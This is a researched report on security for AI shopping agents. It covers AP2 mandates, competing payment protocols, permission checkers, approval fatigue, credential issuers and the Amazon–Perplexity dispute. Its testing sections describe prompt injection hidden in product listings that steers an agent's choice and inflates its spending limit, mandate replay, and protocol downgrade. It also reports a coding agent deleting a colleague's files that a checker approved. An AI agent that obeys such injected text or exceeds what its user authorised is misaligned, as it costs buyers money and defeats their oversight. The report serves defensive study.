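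The open checkout mandate names three shops, and the shop that gets the order doesn't need to know about the other two. If the agent deleted their names, the manager's signature would no longer match. Selective disclosure avoids this problem by having the manager sign digests of the names instead of the names.

The software that prepares the mandate adds a different random string to each shop's name and computes a digest of the result. The signed mandate contains the three digests. When the agent orders from one of the shops, it sends the mandate along with that shop's name and random string. The shop computes the digest from these, finds it in the mandate and knows that the manager approved the shop. It cannot work out the other two shops' names from their digests.

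Without the random strings, a shop could compute digests of its competitors' names and look for a match. The shop can still count the digests, so AP2 lets the approval screen add meaningless ones. The agent can't widen its permission by hiding names, because a shop may accept the order only if its own name is among those the agent reveals.

After the purchase, the parties normally know the following:

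| | Shop | Wallet | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten monitors, model A | Yes | No | No |
| Total of $1,960 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit of $2,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The other two shops | No | No | No |

In a dispute, an arbitrator can use the matching digests to reconnect the shop's records with the payment records. AP2 leaves others to decide how long to keep the records and who wins the dispute.

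### Whose signature is on the mandate?

Signing a mandate requires a private key, which the manager may not want to look after. AP2 offers two arrangements. In the first, an issuer that shops already trust, such as a bank, puts a credential on the manager's phone, and the phone signs the mandates. The same credential works with any agent. In the second, the company that provides the agent shows the manager the mandate on its own screen and then signs with its own key.

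The provider's signature is easier to arrange, but it is weaker evidence. If the manager denies approving a purchase and the provider disagrees, the only evidence is a signature that the provider could have made by itself. Each shop must also decide which providers to trust, which becomes difficult when there are many.

### Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI

Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell approved shopping agents from other bots. An agent signs each web request with its private key, and the shop looks up the matching public key in a directory. The signature covers the site's address, the page, the time and a number that the agent uses only once. The agent also marks each request to show whether it is browsing or paying.

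Unlike an agent's name, this signature can't be faked without the key. The shop learns from it that an approved agent is contacting the shop, but not whether the manager wanted ten monitors, or any at all.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets someone complete a purchase from a shop inside a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The shop keeps control of the basket, and the agent pays with a token. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the token is limited by amount, currency, shop, checkout session and expiry. A thief who steals the token for the monitors can't use it at another shop or to spend $5,000. But the protocol does not require a record signed by the buyer. If the manager later denies approving the purchase, the shop has to rely on the chatbot company's account of what happened.

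Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, closely resembles AP2. It has three layers of signatures. The card issuer or another credential provider vouches for the user's key, the user signs the purchase or its limits, and, if the user is away, the agent signs the final purchase. It also uses selective disclosure. Its main advantage is that the company that knows the cardholder vouches for the key, so a shop doesn't have to rely on the agent company's word.

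| System | What a successful check proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent recently sent this request | That the user asked for this purchase |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The token is valid for this shop, checkout and amount | What the buyer approved, except through the platform's records |
| Verifiable Intent | The user's key signed the purchase or limits that cover it | That the limits match what the user wanted |
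| AP2 | The user's key, or the agent provider's, signed the purchase or limits that cover it | The same, and possibly that the user really approved them |

The monitor shop could combine these systems, using Visa's protocol to let the agent into the site and AP2 to check the order. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for shopping by agents, can already carry AP2's mandates. UCP's *ap2 mandates* describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds. But UCP uses AP2 only if both the shop and the agent's platform have declared that they support it.

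### Testing whether a mandate works twice

Researchers have tested AP2 in four ways. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) simulated attackers who reused a valid, signed mandate or redirected it to another shop. Their basic checker stopped none of the attacks. It tested only the signature and the expiry date, which they understood to be what AP2 required at the time.

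The improved checker added a single-use number and a digest that ties the mandate to one task, agent, shop and scope. It stopped every attack and blocked no genuine orders. It took about 3.8 milliseconds per order at 10,000 orders a second.

Neither score is surprising, because catching a repeat takes little more than a record of the numbers already seen, which only one of the checkers keeps. The 3.8 milliseconds is more useful, because a delay that short isn't a plausible reason for a wallet to skip the check. Version 0.2, released two months later, links mandates to baskets more strongly but still makes it optional to reject overlapping purchases.

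### Testing whether a shop can steer the agent

Debi and colleagues attacked the agent before anyone signed anything. They built a shopping agent on version 0.1 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten normal trials, it never put an irrelevant product first. They then hid instructions in one product's description, as a dishonest seller might, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the choice clearly contradicted the user's request.

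In a separate test, a malicious user tried to obtain another customer's data. This worked in two of ten trials, and in three more the agent made a partial attempt.

Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. The trials used only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old, and the user was present and might have noticed the wrong shoes before paying. But the weakness exists whatever the exact rate, because a mandate records the agent's choice but not the reason for it, so every mandate in these tests would have been valid.

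### Testing how the limits get written

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of version 0.2. It lists 48 threats across five ways of building an AP2 system and rates eight of them high in at least one. Eight outside raters scored 25 of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original rater's. The scores assume no added defences. Some of the threats, such as stolen keys and tampered software, would affect almost any payment system.

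The researchers demonstrated all eight high-rated threats on their own test system because no complete public AP2 system existed. In one demonstration, the user wants a camera for at most $50. A dishonest shop persuades the agent to propose an $80 limit with no restriction on who gets paid. The shop also persuades the agent to present the extra $30 as room for additional charges. The user approves, and the shop charges $80 for the same camera.

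This is more serious than a bad ranking because the attacker can loosen the limits meant to contain the attack. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum, flag any missing restriction, and reject a limit above the one the user set. The screen can reject a higher limit only if it has the user's original limit to compare against. The simplest solution might be for the manager, not the agent, to type "$2,000" into the screen.

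Another demonstration exploited the information an agent supplies about fraud risk. Google's sample software didn't check where this information came from, so a thief with a stolen card could claim to have passed an extra identity check. The remedy is to accept such claims only when they are signed by a party that could know whether they are true. In a third demonstration, the agent accepted a lookalike service that used version 0.1, and the purchase lost the protections of version 0.2 without either side noticing. An agent can prevent this by stopping whenever the service isn't exactly the one it expects.

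The researchers also wrote a scanner to find these weaknesses. With all its methods switched on, it found 14 of 18 threats in their test systems. It would probably be useful to developers, but a clean result doesn't prove that a system is safe.

### Checking the rules by computer

Jiang and colleagues analysed four protocols: AP2, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol. The last two let software pay for web services as it requests them. The researchers wrote each protocol's rules in a form that a program called Tamarin can check. Tamarin models an attacker who can read, change and repeat messages, then either proves that a bad outcome is impossible or produces a sequence of steps that leads to it.

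One such sequence concerns x402 payments on the Cardano blockchain. The rules allowed a seller to deliver the goods while the payment was still waiting to be processed. The network could then cancel the payment, leaving the seller unpaid. A Tamarin proof showed that requiring confirmation before delivery removed the problem.

Across 86 cases, the researchers reproduced 46 known or test problems and found 40 new ones, spread over all four protocols. They confirmed ten of the new findings with working demonstrations or other evidence from the software. The other 30 are gaps in the written rules, which a careful developer may already have closed. They reported all their findings to the protocols' developers, who were still investigating or fixing some of them in September 2026.

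### What AP2's designers say about prompt injection

This is consistent with AP2's own documentation, which "assumes that preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every AI model in the system as a possible attacker. AP2 relies on the mandate's limits to cap the damage a misled agent can do. The shop's signature also stops anyone else from altering its offer.

That answer is reasonable once the manager has approved sensible limits. Suppose model B costs $150 and is just as good, but hidden text persuades the agent to buy model A for $190. The company loses $400, which is far better than sending $1,950 to a fraudster. The answer is much less convincing for the camera, because the attack came before the limits existed. In that case, AP2 depends on the user reading the approval screen carefully, which people who use an agent to save time may not do.

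### Who uses these systems?

AP2 has been analyzed more than it has been used. When Aviv and colleagues ran their tests, Google's public software covered only part of the protocol. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance when it released version 0.2, and two of the alliance's working groups are continuing the work.

The largest transaction count comes from x402, which reported more than 75 million payments in 30 days. Its typical customer is a program paying for data or access to a service, so the count is weak evidence of how often agents buy monitors. A one-cent payment also counts the same as a $2,000 one.

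Card networks are signing up AI companies quickly. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Visa was still preparing banks and shops to accept purchases by agents.

PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenised versions of customers' existing cards. A tokenised card has a substitute number, so the agent never handles the real one, and the customer keeps the card's rewards. Mastercard has also partnered with OpenAI (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce*, 2026) and with the blockchain company Alchemy, whose payment option for agents was due in September (PYMNTS, *Mastercard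 and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments*, 2026).

A partner in production may handle ten purchases a day or ten million. More useful figures would be how many agent purchases buyers dispute and how often a signed mandate settles the dispute. If buyers disputed one agent purchase in 200, a million purchases would produce 5,000 disputes, enough to compare those that had mandates with those that didn't. A manager who receives ten unwanted monitors will probably ask the shop for a refund long before anyone checks a signature. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* (2026), Visa's Pavan HS lists service after the purchase, identity and fraud controls among the questions that agents raise for shops.

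## How can limits on an agent match what the user wants?

Delegation tokens and open mandates can carry limits to a receiver, but somebody has to decide what the limits are. The office manager asked for ten monitors, for at most $2,000, by Friday. Software can check the number, the price and the promised delivery date. But the agent could find ten refurbished 17-inch monitors at $185 each, plus $150 for shipping, from a seller nobody at the office has heard of. The seller promises delivery on Friday and doesn't accept returns. The order would meet every limit but leave the company with small monitors that it doesn't want and can't return.

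The manager could have prevented this by adding more limits:

| What the request leaves out | A limit that software could check |
|---|---|
| Size | 24 to 27 inches |
| Condition | New |
| Seller | Three named shops |
| Delivery cost | The $2,000 includes shipping and tax |
| Returns | Free for at least 30 days |

Each of these limits can also exclude a good order. Many "24-inch" monitors measure 23.8 inches, so a strict minimum of 24 would reject them. The list is still incomplete because it doesn't mention sockets, so monitors with only VGA inputs would pass.

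Agents are not good at filling such gaps. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested seven AI models on 662 shopping tasks based on real Amazon products. The best model chose a suitable product in 57 per cent of them. Average accuracy fell from 52 per cent when a request only hinted at one or none of the shopper's requirements to 27 per cent when it only hinted at three or more. Adding explicitly stated requirements did not have this effect. Newer models would probably score higher, but they too have to guess at a preference the manager never mentioned.

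### Turning a request into rules

South and colleagues propose that an AI model translate the user's words into structured rules. In their example, a user lets an agent work on the files for one project but not on any financial folders. The model finds the folders that match and writes a rule for each. The user corrects and approves the rules, and ordinary software enforces them.

One recommendation is to limit mainly what the agent can reach, such as particular files, accounts or websites, because software can list these. Tasks are harder to define. For example, software can check whether a shop is on an approved list, but a model may misjudge whether a purchase counts as office equipment.

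South and colleagues left the accuracy of the translation to future work, and later tests suggest that it is a weak point. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) had a model write rules in a single pass, as a baseline for a more careful method. The model got the rule wrong for 62.5 per cent of policies meant to forbid something, and left out the condition in 60 per cent of policies that depended on who owned something. It commonly turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. For the monitors, "the shop we used last time" might become any shop.

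A model can also check the finished rules against the original sentence. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this caught 94.6 per cent of 650 errors the researchers had inserted. The check is less useful when the first model writes no rule, because there is nothing to compare with the sentence. It also can't catch anything the manager forgot to say.

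The manager therefore has to review the rules, which must be precise enough for software and plain enough for someone who has never read a policy language. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem as unresolved. It suggests, among other things, ready-made templates for common tasks. A template for office equipment could include fields for size, condition and returns, so the manager wouldn't have to think of them. Templates look like the most practical option, since agents handle stated requirements much better than unstated ones.

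### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

With fixed rules, ordinary software compares each action with the limits. The same order always gets the same result, hidden text on a web page can't make the software approve an action that breaks the limits, and a shop can run the check itself. Alternatively, a second AI model can check whether each action fits the request. A model can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, and might flag ten refurbished 17-inch monitors as an odd choice for an office.

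Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, compared five systems on 97 simulated banking, travel and office tasks. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a regular rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. The researchers asked each system whether it would also allow actions that the task didn't need, such as redirecting another payment to a stranger. They gave an irreversible payment 27 times the weight of a harmless look at a file. These are the results with the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, writing the rules or making the judgements:

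| System | How it decides | Unneeded permission left open | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Rules that a model writes and updates during the task | 10% | None |
| AC4A | Rules that a model writes once | 11% | −35 points |
| CaMeL | A plan made in advance, with rules about where data came from | 9% | −22 points |
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each action | 8% | −11 points |
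| Claude Code's auto mode | A model judges each action | 30% | −3 points |

Neither approach is better overall. Models judging each action produced both the best and the worst figures for unneeded permission, although auto mode was tested on fewer cases and is mainly meant to stop destructive actions. The rules were both too permissive and too strict. Progent would have let the agent set the rent to 0.01, while CaMeL blocked the correct rent of 1,200.

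Exact rules written from the answer key left only 0.2 per cent open, while rules that named the right tools but allowed any amount or payee left 36 per cent open. Fixed rules can therefore be very tight if somebody knows the right ones.

A model's judgement also depends on what the user has spelled out. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three programming agents, each with a checker, a model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker allowed it. Overall, the checkers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of actions that went beyond the task. But 132 of these 143 actions broke only rules that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent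 had read.

When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers approved only 8 to 26 per cent of the same actions and wrongly blocked fewer legitimate ones. The agents also proposed nothing out of scope in 384 new runs. Switching to a stronger checking model did not reliably help. However, the added rules were complete because they came from the answer key, and a busy manager would not write a complete set.

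Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that overstepped a request and blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said as giving more permission than it did.

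For a purchase, it makes sense to use fixed rules for the amount, payee and delivery address, and to let a model refuse or question orders that pass them. If the model can't override the rules, an attacker who fools it can still only place orders that the rules allow.

### Why asking about every step fails

The manager could instead approve each of the agent's actions. In 2025 South warned that users would face thousands of such requests and start approving them by reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests. This figure supports South's warning but doesn't alone prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

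The same post describes a more telling experiment. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for auto mode. But even if real users refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

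Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which nobody had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules reduced interruptions but let more unrequested actions through. No real money was at stake, so some participants may have approved extras like the lounge pass because they liked the idea of them.

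The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports. In 31 of them, the request showed a technical command without explaining its effect, and in 80, users had switched approvals off.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much better information helps. In one of their scenarios, the user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks harmless but contains the full invoices. Eighty volunteers judged requests like this, in four groups:

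| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full history | 33% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. Better information also made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests. At 33 seconds each, 50 requests a day would take nearly half an hour, and few people would keep reading them properly, so informative requests have to be rare.

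### Asking only when the risk is high

Suppose the manager wants only orders above $500 to need her approval. Like any limit on single payments, this threshold has to apply to the running total. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could avoid approval by splitting a $1,950 payment into four payments below $500.

Price alone is also a poor measure of risk. A $1,900 order from the usual shop with free returns is safer than a $400 bank transfer to a stranger. It would be better for the agent to ask whenever the seller is new, the payment is hard to reverse or the total passes $500. The 17-inch monitors would trigger this rule, and the manager could notice the size. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that requests should show whether the action can be undone.

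It may also help to ask the user to approve the whole purchase instead of each step. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Users probably rejected many of those plans over taste rather than danger, but the manager's objection to a 17-inch screen is also about taste.

### Showing the real order

A manager's approval gives little protection if the agent writes the text that the manager reads. A hijacked agent could describe a $1,950 payment to a fraudster as a purchase of ten monitors from the usual shop.

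European payment law guards against a similar trick with a rule called dynamic linking. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code must be specific to both, so it stops working if anyone changes either one.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) extends this idea to other actions by agents. Software that the agent can't reach creates the approval screen from the exact action that will run. The user's phone signs a digest of that action, and the software carries out only that action. In tests with AI models as approvers, this screen exposed most of the changes that the agent's description had hidden, such as an extra recipient on an email. No people took part in the tests, so it is unclear how many would read the screen.

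In these tests, the separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trustworthy screen on the same computer. The phone should matter more if malware controls the computer, as happened at Bangladesh Bank.

Attacks can succeed even when the screen is accurate, because a fraudster can give a fake shop a convincing name and a hijacked agent can keep asking for approval. If the manager refuses 60 per cent of requests and decides each one independently, the agent has a 78 per cent chance of getting approval within three attempts. The system should therefore block repeated requests after a refusal. Kodathala and colleagues limited repeated requests, but floods of requests still succeeded about half the time against their simulated approvers.

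A manager is even more likely to approve an agent's mistaken purchase if the approval screen shows only the amount and the payee. "$2,000 to Screen Bargains" is accurate, but the manager also needs to see "17-inch, refurbished, no returns".

### Caps, delays and refunds

Other measures limit the damage from a bad order that nobody notices in time. A $2,000 cap keeps a theft from exceeding that amount but does nothing about the small monitors.

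The bank could hold any payment to a new payee for a day and notify the manager. The manager could then notice either the fake shop or the small monitors before the money leaves. But the warning, like a bank's call-back, has to go through a channel the attacker doesn't control. If the agent has control of the manager's email, a prompt injection could make it delete the warning. The delay can also make a genuine order miss its Friday deadline.

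Limiting an agent to reversible purchases helps most with honest mistakes. If the agent orders the wrong monitors from a seller that accepts returns, the company may lose only the postage. A fake shop can also promise free returns, so the company has to rely on the bank or card issuer to recover its money after a fraud.

### What the receiver can verify

The shop and the bank can check some of these protections themselves, but not all:

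| Protection | What a receiver can verify | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits | That the order fits the limits it has received | That the limits match what the manager wants |
| A model's check on the agent's side | At most, a signed statement that the check took place | That the model judged correctly |
| Approval above a threshold | That a signed approval covers this order | That the agent hasn't split its spending among other receivers |
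| Approval on a phone | That the manager's key signed this amount and payee | That the phone showed them and the manager read them |
| Spending cap | The total of the orders it has handled | What the agent has spent elsewhere |
| Delay | That it held the order for the full time | That the warning reached the manager |
| Returns and refunds | Its own terms | That the other businesses involved will honour theirs |

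A receiver can't tell a careful approval from a careless one, because the signature is the same. If the manager approves a payment to the fake shop after 50 harmless requests, the bank has signed evidence that the company authorised it, and the company will probably bear the loss. Banks and agent providers therefore have a reason to send more approval requests than anyone will read.

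## Who should issue agent credentials and decide which agents to trust?

A signed token helps the monitor shop only if the shop has some reason to trust the signer. Anybody could set up a company called Reliable Agents tomorrow and sign credentials for whatever software it liked. So somebody the shop trusts has to vouch for the manager and the agent. There are five obvious candidates, and each knows different things:

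| Issuer | What it knows first-hand | What it has to learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's provider | Which agent is running and what the user told it | Who the user really is |
| The user's bank or identity wallet | Who the user is | What the agent's software does |
| A card network | Which providers it has registered and which cards they may use | What the user asked for |
| An industry body | Whether the software passed its tests | Anything about this user or this order |
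| A government | The legal identity of people and companies | Which agents they use, and for what |

Only the provider has seen the manager's request, and the provider would be a party to any dispute about it.

### What each issuer would answer for

The provider is the easiest issuer to set up, because it already runs the agent and has an account for the manager. But it would be vouching for its own product. It usually has no contract requiring it to compensate the shop for a mistake, and a small provider may not have the money to do so. If shops respond by accepting only famous providers, people who run a free model on their own computers will be shut out, however careful they are.

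A bank has to check who its customers are, and payment law already makes it bear some losses from impersonation. If issuing a credential also made the bank liable for the agent's mistakes, it would probably refuse to vouch for agents it had not tested. People without a bank account could not use a bank credential, and requiring one would be excessive for a task such as booking a library room.

Card networks can act faster. They can fine providers that break their rules, and their chargeback rules already help decide whether the shop or the card issuer bears a disputed loss. But their authority covers only card payments, and they have little reason to welcome agents that pay by bank transfer. A provider that a network refused to register could lose every shop that relied on the network's list.

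An industry body can test and certify software. Certification normally means that the product passed the tests, and the certifier doesn't promise to pay if it fails later. Small developers may not be able to afford the tests.

Governments have the most authority to vouch for people and companies, but they may not know when an employee has lost permission to spend. In Brazil's national certificate system, employers couldn't revoke their own employees' certificates. A national scheme may also exclude foreigners and people without official documents, and whether it is liable for its errors depends on the country's law.

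Different issuers can vouch for different things. The manager's bank or wallet could vouch for the manager's key, and the provider or an industry body could vouch for the agent's software. The manager would sign the spending limit. Each issuer could then be liable for what it was in a position to know. The bank would pay if it gave a credential to an impostor, and the provider would pay if its agent broke a recorded limit.

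This leaves the shop with many issuers to assess. If 10,000 shops each assessed 50 issuers, they would make 500,000 assessments, and most would be poor. A shared list would require only 50 assessments.

Web browsers already rely on shared lists of this kind, in which browser makers decide which certification authorities may vouch for websites. In 2011 hackers broke into one authority, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The removal protected users, but a list keeper that can put a company out of business this quickly should not also compete with it. Banks avoided depending on Citibank's MARTI format by founding SWIFT as a cooperative they owned. Shops, banks and agent providers could form a similar cooperative, although their customers would need a say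 too.

### What standards bodies and governments have done

In NIST's concept paper, which was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, Booth and colleagues asked how an agent might prove its authority, what information its identity must include, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They also asked whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or an organisation, and how to keep an agent's permissions to a minimum when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

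They also asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task. If the shopping agent always has the same identifier, the shop can remember that the agent sent three bad orders last month, but it can also build up a history of the manager's purchases. If the identifier changes with each task, the shop learns less about the manager, but a bad agent can come back under a new name.

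The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for 10 November. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, planned to explain what NIST had learned from the responses and how they had shaped a project to demonstrate agent identification, authentication and authorisation. The paper says the project should lead to a practice guide with examples built in NIST's laboratories from commercial products. The project may not help the monitor shop for some time, because it would start with agents inside one organisation, where the employer is the natural issuer.

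CAISI, NIST's AI centre, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It does not license agents or keep a list of trusted ones.

The FIDO Alliance is closer to the shop's problem. Its Payments Technical Working Group is developing standards for agent payments and can build on both AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The alliance could also reuse its existing certification programmes. Kaushik, its technology chief, warns that without coordination, protocols will represent consent and limits differently. For example, one might count shipping towards the manager's $2,000 limit and another might not. Kaushik is arguing for the alliance's own work, but the confusion between dollars and cents in AP2's examples suggests the danger is real. A common format would not settle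 who may issue a mandate or which issuers a shop should accept.

A 2024 EU regulation gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer people a digital identity wallet. Using one is voluntary. The wallet can prove a single fact, such as the user's age, without revealing the rest, and it can create legally binding signatures. It identifies people and organisations, and the user has to stay in control of it, so the manager could not hand it to an agent. But the manager could use it once, to sign a mandate with limits, and let the agent shop with its own key. That seems a good fit if shops outside the user's country accept the mandate.

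The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI. An agent that fills in a shop's order form may not be dealing with a person, so this rule does little to help the shop's computer recognize it as AI.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave a public register of identity-checking companies a legal basis. Like the EU wallet, the scheme identifies people, so it could support an agent's credential but not serve as one. Singapore's voluntary January 2026 governance framework for AI agents recommends giving each agent its own identity and tying it to a responsible person or department. This is sensible advice for a company managing its own agents, but a foreign shop would still need a reason to believe the company's claims about them.

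### Can a shop turn away an agent its customer has authorised?

A shop might not want agents even if the manager's credentials are valid. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over this issue since November 2025.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Comet did not label its requests to show that an agent was active. Amazon could have used such a label to block the agent. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and in March 2026 a district judge called the case a close one but granted an injunction against the assistant.

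The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith reasoned that the law punishes a person or company that enters a computer without permission, and that the user entered Amazon's computers, using the assistant only as a tool. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity, had explained that Perplexity's servers never connect directly to Amazon's.

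Amazon argued that the assistant's independent actions should count as Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers direct them. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. That comparison is rather weak, since Safari doesn't choose the product. But Amazon's argument had a worse problem. Smith pointed out that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, customers who used the assistant might be committing a crime by helping.

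The ruling concerns only what counts as access under the hacking laws, on the evidence then before the court, and it expressly leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

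By December 2026, the dispute had moved from hacking law to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The contract argument follows quite naturally from the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, because if it is the customer who visits the store, it is also the customer who agreed to Amazon's terms.

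The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, and showing its users a notice that unauthorised agents violate those terms. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says these details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Even so, the login would look to Amazon like an ordinary customer's.

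Amazon argues that it should have a right to refuse agents because apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. Constantin quotes Amazon's comparison with food delivery apps and restaurants. Shops also pay for many of the returns and chargebacks when an agent buys the wrong thing. Amazon told the court that Comet's assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, but the judges found this weak evidence of harm to Amazon, partly because customers had chosen to use the assistant.

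Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" customers with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable monitor is bad for a business that sells advertising space above that listing. Amazon may well have both motives, and a court would struggle to separate them.

It seems reasonable to let a small shop refuse agents for any lawful reason, because the manager can go elsewhere. That argument is less convincing for a marketplace that many customers can't easily avoid. Such a marketplace could require agents to identify themselves, show the customer's permission and meet published security conditions, as long as its own agents had to meet the same conditions. Amazon would then get the openness it asks for. But if it could also use this identification to turn away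 every competitor, agents would have good reason to stop identifying themselves.

A shop that dislikes agents can refuse to issue them access tokens, however good their credentials are. A mandate from the manager's bank would prove that the manager wanted the agent to shop there, but the shop could still refuse the agent.

### Objections to registering agents

If every agent needs a registered identity, whoever checks that identity can record what the agent's user reads and buys. If each shop had to contact the issuer before accepting a credential, the issuer could learn even more than a shop, because it would see every shop where the agent used the credential.

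There are good technical ways to protect users' privacy. An agent can use a different identifier at each shop, shops can check signatures without contacting the issuer, and selective disclosure can hide the fields a shop doesn't need. An issuer can also give out tokens that prove the holder passed a check but that the issuer can't later link to that holder. The drawback is that a shop can't report a particular user's agent for bad behaviour if nobody can tell whose agent it was.

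These protections matter much less for the monitor order, where the shop has the office's address anyway, than for things people now do anonymously, such as reading about an illness or sending the police a tip. An agent should therefore not need a named credential to read a public page, even if it needs one to spend $2,000. Websites concerned about the cost of serving enormous numbers of pages to agents can limit requests, which addresses the problem more directly than a register of names.

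One objection to registration is that it favours large companies. If certification cost $50,000, a provider with a million users would pay five cents per user, while a provider with 500 users would pay $100 per user. A large provider might welcome strict requirements because its smaller rivals couldn't meet them.

The best argument for a shared register is that shops will screen agents anyway. Without one, a busy shop will probably accept only the two or three providers it has heard of, which is worse for a newcomer than a fair test. An open standard also makes it harder for one company to lock everyone into its own system, which is part of Kaushik's case for the FIDO Alliance's work. But a small provider gains little from an open standard if the company that keeps the register can refuse to list it without giving a reason.

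A register could reduce the problem by publishing its criteria, explaining refusals and letting providers appeal to someone independent. It could also admit new providers at low cost, start them with a low spending limit, say $100 per purchase, and raise the limit as they build a good record. Fraudsters would try to build good records too, so the register would have to raise limits slowly.

### If the signatures weaken

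All these credentials depend on digital signatures. If a mathematical weakness let a thief work out a private key from the matching public key, the thief's signatures would pass every check, and keeping the private key in secure hardware wouldn't help. A thief with the shopping agent's key could misuse that agent's mandates, and one with an issuer's key could create credentials for agents and customers that don't exist.

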